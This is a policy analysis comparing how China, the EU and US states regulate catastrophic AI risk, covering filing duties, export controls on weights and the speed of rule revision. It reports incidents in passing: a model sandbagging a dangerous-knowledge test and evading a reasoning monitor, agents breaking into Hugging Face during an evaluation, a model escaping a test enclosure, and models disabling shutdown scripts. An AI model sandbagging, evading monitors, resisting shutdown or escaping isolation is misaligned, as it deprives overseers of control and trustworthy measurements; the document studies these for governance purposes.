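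A more basic problem is that a model could hide its abilities. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI doesn't claim that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it concluded that if the model did try to do so secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Any rule triggered by a test score depends on the model performing as well as it can. Result rules like the Chinese pass rate have a similar problem, since a model could behave well only when it recognises a test.

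Finally, the developer judges its own model. OpenAI chose Astra's tests, set the pass marks, interpreted the results and decided that its safeguards were sufficient. The usual defence is that nobody else knows the model as well. OpenAI also brought in outside testers, including Irregular for cybersecurity and the non-profit SecureBio for biology. SecureBio measured the highest virology scores it had seen, in line with OpenAI's results. But the UK AI Security Institute could not complete its planned tests of whether Astra can evade monitors while working as an agent, and noted that its testing time had been limited. Outside testers can confirm a company's measurements, but those OpenAI brought in had no power to overrule its decision.

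### Could either side use the other's form?

Companies already write checklists, because the safeguards they apply once a model reaches a threshold are mostly action rules, such as encryption, isolation and monitoring. An inspector could check these much as a Chinese assessor checks a keyword list. Companies also measure both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers permitted ones, as the two Chinese refusal banks do. Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model, refused 84.3% of harmful coding requests and helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted ones. Under the Chinese pass marks, it would fail the first test and pass the second. The Chinese questions are different, so this comparison can't show which chatbot is safer, but it does show that states and companies can both use this method, and that the company version lacks only a binding pass mark.

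The state can also write if-then rules. The European code already requires companies to have risk tiers, though the companies define the tiers themselves. Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators require tests for catastrophic risk and oblige frontier developers to maintain if-then policies. They argue that this fits China's emergency system, whose first two phases are prevention and early warning. The numerical thresholds in GB/T 45654 apply to a model's outputs rather than its capabilities. They show that regulators are willing to use numbers, but Zhang and colleagues go too far in taking them as evidence that regulators are willing to impose "capability-based" safety standards.

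China has some of the parts needed for a capability rule. The voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sets a red line for models that make harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread, and lists tests for this, including the biology part of WMDP. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on further development or release. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute with government ties, examined fifteen Chinese models that write code and rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code. China's draft export controls also use measurable cutoffs, though for a different purpose.

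A Chinese if-then clause for Lantern could require the start-up, before filing, to give independent testers a version of the model without its refusal training. If this version beats most experts on a virology test, or the testers cannot rule out that it would, the CAC would withhold acceptance until a separate team has made a fixed number of attempts to get dangerous instructions out of the finished chatbot and has failed every time. The trigger would measure ability, the condition for release would be a result rule, and the start-up could choose its own safeguards.

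The testers would have to keep their questions secret, because developers could train on published questions, such as those in the WMDP benchmark, or a model could recognise them. Since a standard is public, it could describe the method and the pass mark but leave the questions to the testers, much as OpenAI's partners supply unpublished laboratory data.

A clause tied to filing would also take effect too late, because the Interim Measures cover only public services. Astra's most important safeguards applied during training, when a model with its abilities could already have attacked other systems. To address loss of control, the duty would have to be triggered by work inside the company. The state may not know in advance which safeguards would be good enough for a new ability, and OpenAI had to work many of them out as it went along in August. But a regulator could require the developer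 to stop the riskiest work until an outside body has accepted its plan.

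## Deciding which developers, models and activities are covered

China's filing requirement covers services offered to the public, so it does not apply to a laboratory that offers none, however dangerous its models are. A company framework covers the company that wrote it and the models it trains. It can therefore cover such a laboratory, but only if the laboratory has one, and the American laws that require frameworks exclude smaller developers.

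### Which services have to file

Article 2 of the Chinese central government's Interim Measures limits them to generative AI services for the public in mainland China. The filing duty in Article 17 applies only to those services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Neither article mentions how capable the model is.

Those triggers suit a regulator worried about political speech, but they fit catastrophic risk poorly. A chatbot that discusses the news clearly has to file, while a public tool that only designs proteins might not, because it is hard to see how it could mobilise anyone. Yet the protein tool could be much more useful to someone making a biological weapon. The CAC could still decide that such a tool has to file, because the Measures do not define "social mobilization".

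Article 2 also exempts companies, universities, research institutes and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". A hospital that runs a model only for its own doctors does not have to file it, and neither does a developer whose engineers use an unreleased model to write code.

It is less clear whether the Measures cover sales to businesses. Under Article 22, a company that offers generative AI through a programming interface is a provider, so the Measures probably cover a developer that supplies another company's public app. But they do not define "the public", and a developer that sells access to a few banks for their staff to use could argue that it does not serve the public.

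Articles 7 and 8 of the Measures impose some duties on training. Providers must use lawful data and base models, respect intellectual property and personal information, improve the quality of their data and train the people who label it. These duties don't cover what the model has learned to do, and because they fall on "providers", officials will in practice look at the training only after a company has opened a service or applied to open one.

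### Four cases

Suppose the start-up behind Lantern trains a much stronger model called Beacon. The table compares the start-up's position under the Interim Measures with that of a large frontier developer under California's SB 53.

| Case | Chinese filing | Framework under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Beacon is still in training | Not required. Article 2 exempts development without a public service | Covered. The definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has begun to train a large enough model |
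| Only the company's staff use Beacon | Not required. Article 2 exempts a company's own use | Covered. The framework must address internal use, and the company must send the state summaries of its assessments |
| Anyone can download Beacon's weights | Probably not required. Article 2 refers to services that generate content, not to files | Covered. The definition of "deploy" includes letting others copy or modify a model |
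| Beacon serves only customers abroad | Not required. Article 2 refers to the public in mainland China | Covered. The framework duty has no exception for foreign sales |

Being "covered" means only that a company must follow its own framework, which may require very little. Still, the framework duty applies in all four cases, while the filing duty applies in none or at most one.

Open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone may download, are the hardest case for a rule about services. If another Chinese company builds a public chatbot on Beacon's weights, it has to file the chatbot, but someone who runs the weights on his own computer doesn't have to file anything. He runs the model without the keyword filters and monitoring that surround a filed service, and he can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Most large Chinese developers also run a public chatbot, so they go through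 filing anyway, but the CAC then judges the chatbot with its safeguards in place, not what others could do with the weights.

China applies its rules to services that reach its own public, including foreign ones, which the CAC can have blocked under Article 20 if they break Chinese law. It exempts services sold abroad, leaving other countries to protect their own publics. This division of responsibility works for offensive content but less well for cyberattacks, because a customer in one country can use a model hosted in a second to attack a power grid in a third.

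The European Union's treatment of unreleased models is closer to China's than to California's. The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a company places on the European market and exempts research, testing and development before that point. The Code of Practice covers some of this earlier work, because signatories have to start assessing a model while they are still developing it. A model that a company never intends to release is probably still not covered.

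### Who escapes the Western rules

The three American state laws apply their framework duties only to companies above both a training compute cut-off and a revenue cut-off. Europe has a lower compute cut-off and no revenue test.

| Developer | American state laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trains above 10²⁶ operations but has revenue of $500 million or less | No framework duty, though California still requires incident reports | Covered |
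| Has high revenue but trains at or below 10²⁶ operations | Not covered | Presumed to be covered above 10²⁵ |
| Has no framework | Breaks the law if it is above both cut-offs; otherwise owes nothing | Must still assess and mitigate systemic risk under Article 55 |
| Modifies someone else's open model | Not covered unless it uses more than 10²⁶ operations itself | Covered as a provider if the change is large enough |

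The revenue test exempts small businesses and universities, but revenue is a poor indicator of danger. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has no revenue could train the most capable model in the world without being required to write a framework.

A larger gap in the compute test is that it excludes most of the strongest Chinese models. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported that no released Chinese model was estimated to have passed the American cut-off of 10²⁶ operations by 20 October 2026. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that amount. The cut-off therefore excludes Kimi K3, the model that bypassed a test enclosure at the UK AI Security Institute.

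One reason is that China has fewer advanced chips. Another is a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only some of its parameters to process each token (a short piece of text). Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and, going by its name, activates 95 billion at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token. If Alibaba trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, the total would be about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion). A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would need about 4.3 × 10²⁶, well above the American threshold.

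Counting operations therefore makes such models look weaker than they are. A limit on parameter count would cover this model, but ChinaTalk notes that developers choose how many parameters a model has and could stay just below any limit.

**Downstream modifiers** are developers who take a published model and train it further. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it, so a compute cut-off will almost never catch those who do it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a modifier as a new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. This test is sensible for a company building a substantially new product, but it doesn't catch someone who spends a few hundred dollars making a model answer questions about pathogens.

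Only the original developer can do much about the removal of a model's refusals, and only before publishing the weights. A framework could require the company to test a version of the model without its refusals and to keep the weights private if that version is too dangerous. The state laws let companies decide whether to promise this. A company below the cut-offs that has no framework has made no promise that a state could enforce.

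### China's export draft and the weights themselves

China came closer to a rule about models on 16 October 2026, when the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. The ministries would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The catalogue dates from 2001, and CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version, notes that the ministries had last added battery technologies.

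The draft's main entry on large models covers their weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture and methods for training and running them efficiently. A model falls under this entry if it reaches any one of three cut-offs: 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking at the time of export.

Four released Chinese models were above the parameter cut-off in October: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The ranking is much harder to predict because it can concern general performance, a specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or how often people use the model, and the draft does not name the organisations whose rankings count. A cheap, fairly weak model could need a licence because so many people use it.

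Another entry would ban the export of certain offensive cyber technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) describes the banned technology as AI that generates malicious code, adapts it to get around defences and changes it automatically to avoid detection. The ban would apply only if the technology met set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville also lists self-replication and escaping from sandboxes (isolated test environments). Exporting AI that helps people find vulnerabilities would require only a licence, presumably because defenders use it too.

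This ban would be the closest thing in Chinese law to a capability threshold with a fixed consequence. Its scope depends on whether "technology" for writing malicious code includes a general-purpose model that is also good at it. If it does, a developer could not lawfully publish such a model for anyone to download. If the term means only specialised attack tools, the ban would not cover the models that worry safety researchers most.

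None of the AI entries is about biological weapons. The biomedical part of the announcement would ban the export of some techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but the AI controls would cover a model that could explain those techniques only if it were large enough, ranked highly enough or met one of the other conditions.

### How open releases fare

China's Commerce Ministry explained in a question-and-answer statement which ways of selling a restricted model abroad would count as exports. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) discusses them.

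| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through an API, app, website or other online service | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on the user's own device | No licence, though nobody has defined "lightweight" |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| As weights handed to a foreign customer | Licence |
| As newly published open weights | Automatic licence |
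| As weights that were already public | Outside the controls |

A company's first release of a model does not count as already public, so it would need the automatic licence. The ministry promised that most such exports could go ahead as soon as the company reported them. Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licences on technology. Automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days.

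For preventing misuse, this order of strictness is backwards. A company would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one known customer in Singapore, but would get a licence automatically if it gave them to everybody, including criminals. The online service would need no licence, even though it is how most people would use a model to plan an attack.

The rules make more sense as protection for Chinese technology and support for the country's open-source industry than as safety measures. An API lets foreigners use a model without obtaining it. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as aimed mainly at intellectual property, and those on cyber abilities as aimed at state security. The ministry gives safety as a reason for the AI controls as a whole. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported its spokesperson as saying that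 they would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. That is believable for the ban on malicious code, but much less so for a licence that depends on how popular a model is.

Open release is therefore the part of the draft where safety and industrial policy conflict most directly, and for now industrial policy takes priority. This could change without a new rule. Colville argues that the ministries have given themselves a way to later delay or block releases of China's best open models. It is unclear whether they would use it for safety.

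### What is in force

The catalogue changes are only a draft, but a registration requirement took effect the day the ministries published the announcement. Until the final catalogue is issued, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies. This applies if the company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other situations. The requirement also covers exports that had started but not finished by 16 October.

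National Law Review describes registration as a filing before export that does not replace any other authorisation a company needs. Companies also have to decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, which is not always easy. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that helps AI models run more efficiently. Colville thinks there is a case that DeepInfer would need a licence under the draft even though it is not a model, because it supports a DeepSeek model that was then the most used on one popular platform.

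The four triggers do not include open-source releases by name, but ChinaTalk notes that the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant for them. An early report also suggests that open-source releases are covered. According to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use". The word "approval" in the headline is probably an overstatement, since the post described completed procedures and the formal licences do not exist yet.

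Comments closed on 15 November. Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, noted soon afterwards that the consultation had ended and still called the controls proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, also called them proposed, although the law firm seems to have written it before the deadline. Neither mentions a final catalogue or a date for one. Developers therefore have a reason to publish weights before the rule takes effect, because weights that are already public will be exempt.

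### Which gaps matter most

The exemption in Article 2 is the most serious gap in the Chinese system because harm from loss of control can begin during training or internal use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation, not serving customers. If a Chinese developer's agents did the same, filing would not cover that stage. The export draft would not apply either, since it covers technology leaving the country.

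A Chinese regulator that waits for its developers to pass the American cut-off of 10²⁶ operations may act too late. Kimi K3, trained with far less compute, got around a test enclosure in a British laboratory. However, Chinese developers train with less compute than the leading American ones, so the most dangerous internal models are probably in California for now, where SB 53 applies.

Open weights may be the worst gap in coverage for biological weapons. A company can fix a faulty chatbot, block an account or close a service, but it cannot recall files that thousands of people have copied. American law covers the release only if the developer is above both cut-offs, China's filing requirement applies to the service instead of the weights, and the export draft would license the release automatically.

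A rule could address this danger without banning open models by covering only the first release of weights with a new ability. Releasing a model adds little danger if equally capable weights are already available. A ban would also lose the benefits of open models, which outside researchers can examine closely and small companies can afford.

Services sold only abroad matter less because the developer can still monitor customers and end their access, and the country where the customers live can make its own rules. The revenue threshold is also a minor problem while few companies without large sales can afford to train a leading model, but it will become a bigger one if training gets cheaper.

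A regulator could close the largest gaps without supervising every university laboratory. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use and how many parameters it will have, so it can tell in advance whether a size limit will apply. The limit should use both measures, as the Chinese draft does, to catch mixture-of-experts models. A company whose model exceeded the limit would notify the regulator when training began and test the model for dangerous abilities before its staff used it widely.

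Publishing a model's weights should require a separate, stricter test on a version without refusals. China could conveniently add this test to its automatic export licence, because the Commerce Ministry already plans to have companies report such releases in advance. For the few models large enough to need testing, the ministry would have to give up its promise of near-immediate export. The licence would still not cover a model that stays inside a Chinese company. To cover those models, the government would have to narrow the exemption in Article 2 or write a separate rule for developers, because neither the Interim Measures nor Announcement 48 requires a company to report that it has started training a model.

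## Keeping the rules up with AI capabilities

A rule can cover the right developers and still go out of date as their models improve. One way to judge a system is to measure how long it takes to turn a newly recognised danger into a duty. This period starts when regulators or a company first describe the danger in an official text, and ends when developers have to act on it or face consequences. For loss of control in China, the period started in September 2024 at the latest and had not ended by early December 2026.

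### Loss of control in Chinese policy

| Date | Text | Months since version 1.0 | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | 0 | Advice |
| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | 12 | Advice |
| 8 May 2026 | Agent policy from the CAC and two other bodies | 20 | Policy document |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | 24 | Advice |
| 3 November 2026 | Planning agency's announcement on life-cycle standards | 26 | None yet |
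| Still in drafting | National standard for AI agents | – | Mandatory once in force |

At first TC260 treated the danger as a distant possibility. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, it wrote in version 1.0 that it could not rule out a future AI that obtained outside resources, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. TC260 listed this scenario among the indirect effects of AI, along with job losses and the electricity use of data centres. Geopolitechs compares the whole version to a "declaration". The official English text, SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), gives its purpose as promoting consensus and coordinated efforts, so there was no reason to expect it to impose duties.

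Version 2.0 gave developers more to act on. TC260 now described a sudden leap in a system's intelligence, after which the system might seek resources and power. According to Sheehan and Singer, the countermeasures included keeping the final decision with humans at critical stages and considering "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Developers should also keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. TC260 had less to suggest for open models. It warned that criminals could use them to train malicious models, but its main remedy was to assess more carefully how flaws spread from a base model to products built on it. Sheehan and Singer call this unsatisfying.

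The second version also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that the level depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Regulators could later attach duties to these levels, much as companies attach safeguards to capability thresholds. But two of the three factors concern use, so a very capable model that only 50 engineers can access would score low on scale, even though its developer could lose control of it before anyone outside the company knew about it. The national standard that TC260 then began to draft grades AI applications, so it may have the same weakness.

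In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* considers it the first Chinese document to treat agents as a separate subject rather than as another use of language models. The policy lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. It says developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. Mondaq's legal analysis *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* classes the text as a policy document, and Chinese regulators cannot create new penalties in a document of that rank, although news reports describe these points as requirements.

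By September 2026, TC260 could cite real examples of dangerous AI behaviour. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes a short case study of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, models that deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and models that broke out of isolation and into real systems to improve their test scores. The last case closely matches the break-in at Hugging Face two months earlier. TC260 added that AI shows signs of improving itself, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress escape human control. It also called for research into shared principles for catastrophic risk.

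The new version has a separate appendix on agents. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion piece, compares the appendix to a personnel system. An organisation should give each agent an identity and the fewest permissions it needs, have a person approve its high-risk operations, and cancel its credentials when it retires the agent. An inspector could check most of these measures, so they would suit a binding standard better than a general warning about machines that seek power.

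The mandatory agent standard is the most likely to become the first binding rule on the subject. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first of its kind in the world. Regulators clearly have the recent incidents in mind. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that get around sandboxes and attack real systems. The draft covers human intervention and emergency shutdown, which would help in such cases. But a standard for agents may not cover the training of the underlying model, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an evaluation.

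The planning agency's announcement of 3 November could lead to a broader duty. According to Báo Mới, the official Wang Ruomeng promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life of a model, and legislation on data, computing power and algorithms. If "whole life" includes training and internal testing, the new rules could close the gap that Article 2 of the Interim Measures leaves. Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The South Korean broadcaster SBS adds that the authorities would review the rules regularly and revise outdated provisions. Neither outlet reports a date for these plans.

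### How much capabilities grow in 20 months

A rule can take a long time to put in place, even when it is wanted. GB/T 45654, which sets the test for filing, took effect 20 months after TC260 published TC260-003, the document it was based on.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would have doubled five times, a 32-fold increase, in the twenty months the document was on its way to becoming a national standard.

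The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR, which measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, published two estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over the 20 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, all models since 2019 | About 196 days | About 9-fold |
| Anthropic | About 4 months | 32-fold |
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | About 117-fold |

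METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, a small change compared with the spread in the table. Even at the slowest estimated rate, models could handle tasks about nine times as long at the end of the process as at the start.

These figures measure the growth of one ability, mostly in software work, and a model that can work 32 times as long is not 32 times as dangerous. There was also no 20-month gap in regulation, because officials could judge filings by TC260-003 in the meantime. The standard also calls for companies to keep updating their keyword lists and test questions, which partly keeps it from becoming outdated.

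The more serious problem is that models began to carry out tasks as agents rather than only answer questions. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng dates this change to the end of 2025 in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the text of a state television interview. A national test built around a chatbot's answers therefore took effect just as the leading systems were becoming agents. New test questions every month do not help much if the danger is in the actions a system takes before it answers.

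The wait has been longer for loss of control. Nearly 27 months passed between version 1.0 and early December 2026, long enough for task length to grow more than a hundredfold at Anthropic's rate. The wait is 33 months if counted from the passage in TC260-003 on AI that copies or modifies itself.

### Where Chinese regulators have been quick

Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its Framework into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster than the United States had done with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from its National Institute of Standards and Technology. They had some evidence. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0 of China's Framework, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft the standard for grading risks. The mandatory standard on labels for AI-generated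 content was in force within a year of version 1.0.

So far their forecast has been right about labels but wrong about loss of control. A plan or a call for drafters is quick to write because it commits nobody to a particular test. The work on labels also built on Chinese rules that already required providers to mark some synthetic content. For loss of control, TC260 has no earlier requirement to refine and no agreed way to measure success.

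There is some doubt about how much TC260 intends the Framework to lead to duties. It publishes official English translations, and version 1.0 was meant to support China's Global AI Governance Initiative. The foreign ministry has used the third version for diplomacy. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that a spokesman cited it the day after its release, shortly before Xi Jinping's planned trip to Washington. But Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it at China's cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations the following week, and the first version had already led to domestic standards. The agent standard will be a better test of this view than another edition of the Framework.

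TC260's secretariat also issues "practice guides", which take less time to produce than national standards. They explain laws and standards and can respond to incidents or topical security problems. A draft guide from January 2026 sets out general security principles for the use of AI. Its drafters included two large state banks, the health and education ministries' data centres, Huawei and Alibaba Cloud. If a model escaped from a sandbox, the secretariat could soon issue a guide on how developers should test sandboxes. The guide would only be advisory, but TC260-003 was also advisory until officials had a filing procedure to use it in.

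In the fastest response on record, regulators restricted the agent OpenClaw at state-owned enterprises and government agencies in early 2026, without needing a standard. The joint policy on agents did not come until May. Regulators could act first on OpenClaw because the state controls these organisations, and telling a ministry not to install a program takes far less work than writing a test that every developer must pass.

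If an agent turned out to be dangerous in more serious ways, the same power would remove it from many important computers within days. But the power applies to users, and only after release. A private company could keep training the next version, and people outside the state sector could keep running the current one. The OpenClaw case is good evidence that China can respond quickly to a visible product, but much weaker evidence that it can anticipate a dangerous ability.

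HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises an article by China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, who wrote that laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms often lag behind AI in practice. He called for a platform to supervise AI safety and for regular guides on preventing risks.

### Whether regulators can test for the danger

A regulator that wants a binding rule on dangerous capabilities also needs people who can measure them. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one, though they considered the science of measurement immature everywhere.

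Chinese institutions have since described similar gaps. In January 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology wrote that safety testing was becoming harder and that traditional management methods did not fit AI well. Wang Zhiwei, who heads a division at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (September 2026) that China urgently needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safety guardrails, which stop public models from helping with weapons. His centre helped to write version 3.0, so this is an insider's admission that routine testing is inadequate.

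China's industry ministry is building a new AI safety benchmark, but it may not help much with catastrophic risk. In July 2026 one of the ministry's research centres invited companies and experts to help construct it. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The tests will combine automated attacks with human review and include jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

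The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654 also lists 31 risks under five headings, so the research centre has probably adopted the same list. If it has, the new benchmark will test the same risks as the filing test more thoroughly, but will still have no item for weapons uplift, offensive cyber ability or loss of control. The jailbreak tests could still be useful, because a model that resists persistent attempts to extract banned political content might also resist attempts to extract a recipe for a toxin, though testers would have to ask about toxins to know.

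Some groups in China are working on the missing tests. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July, Concordia AI presented results from monitoring 47 frontier models from around the world. HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026) reports that some of the models could find software vulnerabilities by themselves and that AI had begun to improve itself. Concordia also warned that AI can shorten a cycle of hypothesis, experiment and analysis from years to days, which leaves people much less time to review each step. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy have also run or designed tests for dangerous abilities.

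So at least some of the expertise is available, but the CAC has not required those tests. TC260 based its case study of models that evade shutdown and deceive testers on industry reports, not its own experiments. Kimi K3's escape, the best known by a Chinese model, took place in a British government laboratory. Chinese testers may have seen similar behaviour without publishing it, but developers cannot prepare for unannounced tests, and other countries cannot judge how well China is monitoring its own models.

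The American companies have more experience with capability tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic still have trouble keeping theirs hard enough. A state laboratory would have the same problem, with less access to the models. Hiring good testers would help a regulator more than speeding up its drafting procedure, since even a committee that revises its standard every month won't know what to add unless it knows what the newest model can do.

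### How often companies revise

| Text | Dates of known versions | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| TC260's Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, September 2025, September 2026 | 12 months |
| TC260's filing test | February 2024; national standard issued in April 2025 and in force from November | 14 months to issue, 20 to take effect |
| Anthropic's policy | September 2023, October 2024, March and May 2025, then five versions from February to July 2026 | From a few weeks to 13 months |
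| OpenAI's framework | December 2023, April 2025; rewriting began in August 2026 | 16 months |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Third version in September 2025, update in April 2026 | 7 months |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | – |

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) gives the dates for Google DeepMind. TC260's yearly pace, which Wen calls "small steps, quick running" (小步快跑), compares well with that of the companies and was faster than OpenAI's. Only Anthropic has revised its text every few weeks. TC260 can produce a new Framework every September, so the usual contrast between a nimble company and a slow committee is too simple, although TC260 has much more trouble producing new obligations.

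Companies can respond faster than state standards bodies after an incident. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by August OpenAI had tightened its monitoring of training. TC260 described the same kind of behaviour in September, in a non-binding document. OpenAI could act within weeks because it already had the logs and the engineers and did not need anyone else's consent.

A company's rule is voluntary until a law enforces it. Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023, and California's SB 53 took effect about 27 months later, in January 2026. China has now spent almost as long on loss of control since version 1.0. But California does not need a new law for each danger, because a large developer that adds a safeguard to its framework must then comply with it. In China, a new duty still requires a regulator to write or adopt a test. California's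 method is faster, but it only covers dangers that a company chooses to include in its framework.

European law instead requires state-of-the-art evaluation under Article 55, so the duty grows as the science improves, without an amendment. The code also requires companies to define a risk tier beyond their model's current level, which makes them consider the next danger before the model reaches it. This arrangement should stay current longer than a fixed list of questions, but someone still has to decide what counts as state of the art, and a company and the AI Office may disagree about that for months.

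### Fast changes in the wrong direction

Anyone who can tighten a rule quickly can usually loosen it quickly too. Anthropic, the fastest reviser in the table, dropped its general pledge to pause in a February 2026 revision. Google DeepMind's April update, by contrast, made its framework stricter. An outsider can't tell from the number of versions whether a company has tightened or loosened its framework.

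States also loosen rules, as the CAC did when it narrowed its draft filing duty in 2023. A long procedure does not guarantee a stricter text. Turning TC260-003 into GB/T 45654 took more than a year of drafting and consultation, and the new text omits the passage on deception, self-copying and weapons.

The 3 November promise to revise outdated provisions could also make the rules either stricter or looser. An official might call a rule outdated because it doesn't cover what models can now do, or because companies find it a burden. Báo Mới reports that the government plans transition periods to ease the pressure on AI companies, and sandboxes (here, supervised trials under relaxed rules) in which they can make and correct mistakes. Both can be sensible. A sandbox suits a medical chatbot with a few hundred patients, where a doctor can catch a wrong answer, but it is much less suitable for a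 model that might escape from its test environment.

A legislature could let a developer tighten its framework on the day it publishes the change, but require any change that weakens a safeguard to wait 60 days and get the agreement of an outside body. China could similarly let the CAC apply an urgent new test from a practice guide immediately, and require TC260 to explain publicly why it wants to remove a danger from a standard. Such an explanation would have made it harder to miss the disappearance of the passage in TC260-003.

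People will disagree about which changes weaken a rule. Anthropic's "clarification" of its threshold for new weapons is one example. Delaying a change is also a problem when the old rule was wrong, for example if staff must repeat a saturated test while a better one is ready. The outside body would need the power to approve such corrections early and enough technical knowledge to recognise them.

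## Checking from outside whether a developer complied

To check whether a company followed a safety rule, an outsider must be able to read the rule, see the evidence and, ideally, repeat the test. China and the United States each make part of this possible, but for different people.

| | Chinese filing | American company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the rule? | Usually anyone, but sometimes months after the state issues it | Anyone |
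| Who sees the evidence? | The CAC, which publishes only the names of services it accepts | The company and the testers it invites; the public sees a selection |
| Who can repeat the test? | Anyone, for part of it, on a public chatbot or on open weights | Mostly testers to whom the company gives special access |

### Reading the rule

Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy on its website, so readers can check whether it has dropped a promise. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the current text with the 2023 original and reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic's main version history did not mention the change, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

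A journalist checked one promise by one company, which isn't enough to establish how often developers keep their promises. The check does show that outsiders need both the old text and the new one to judge compliance.

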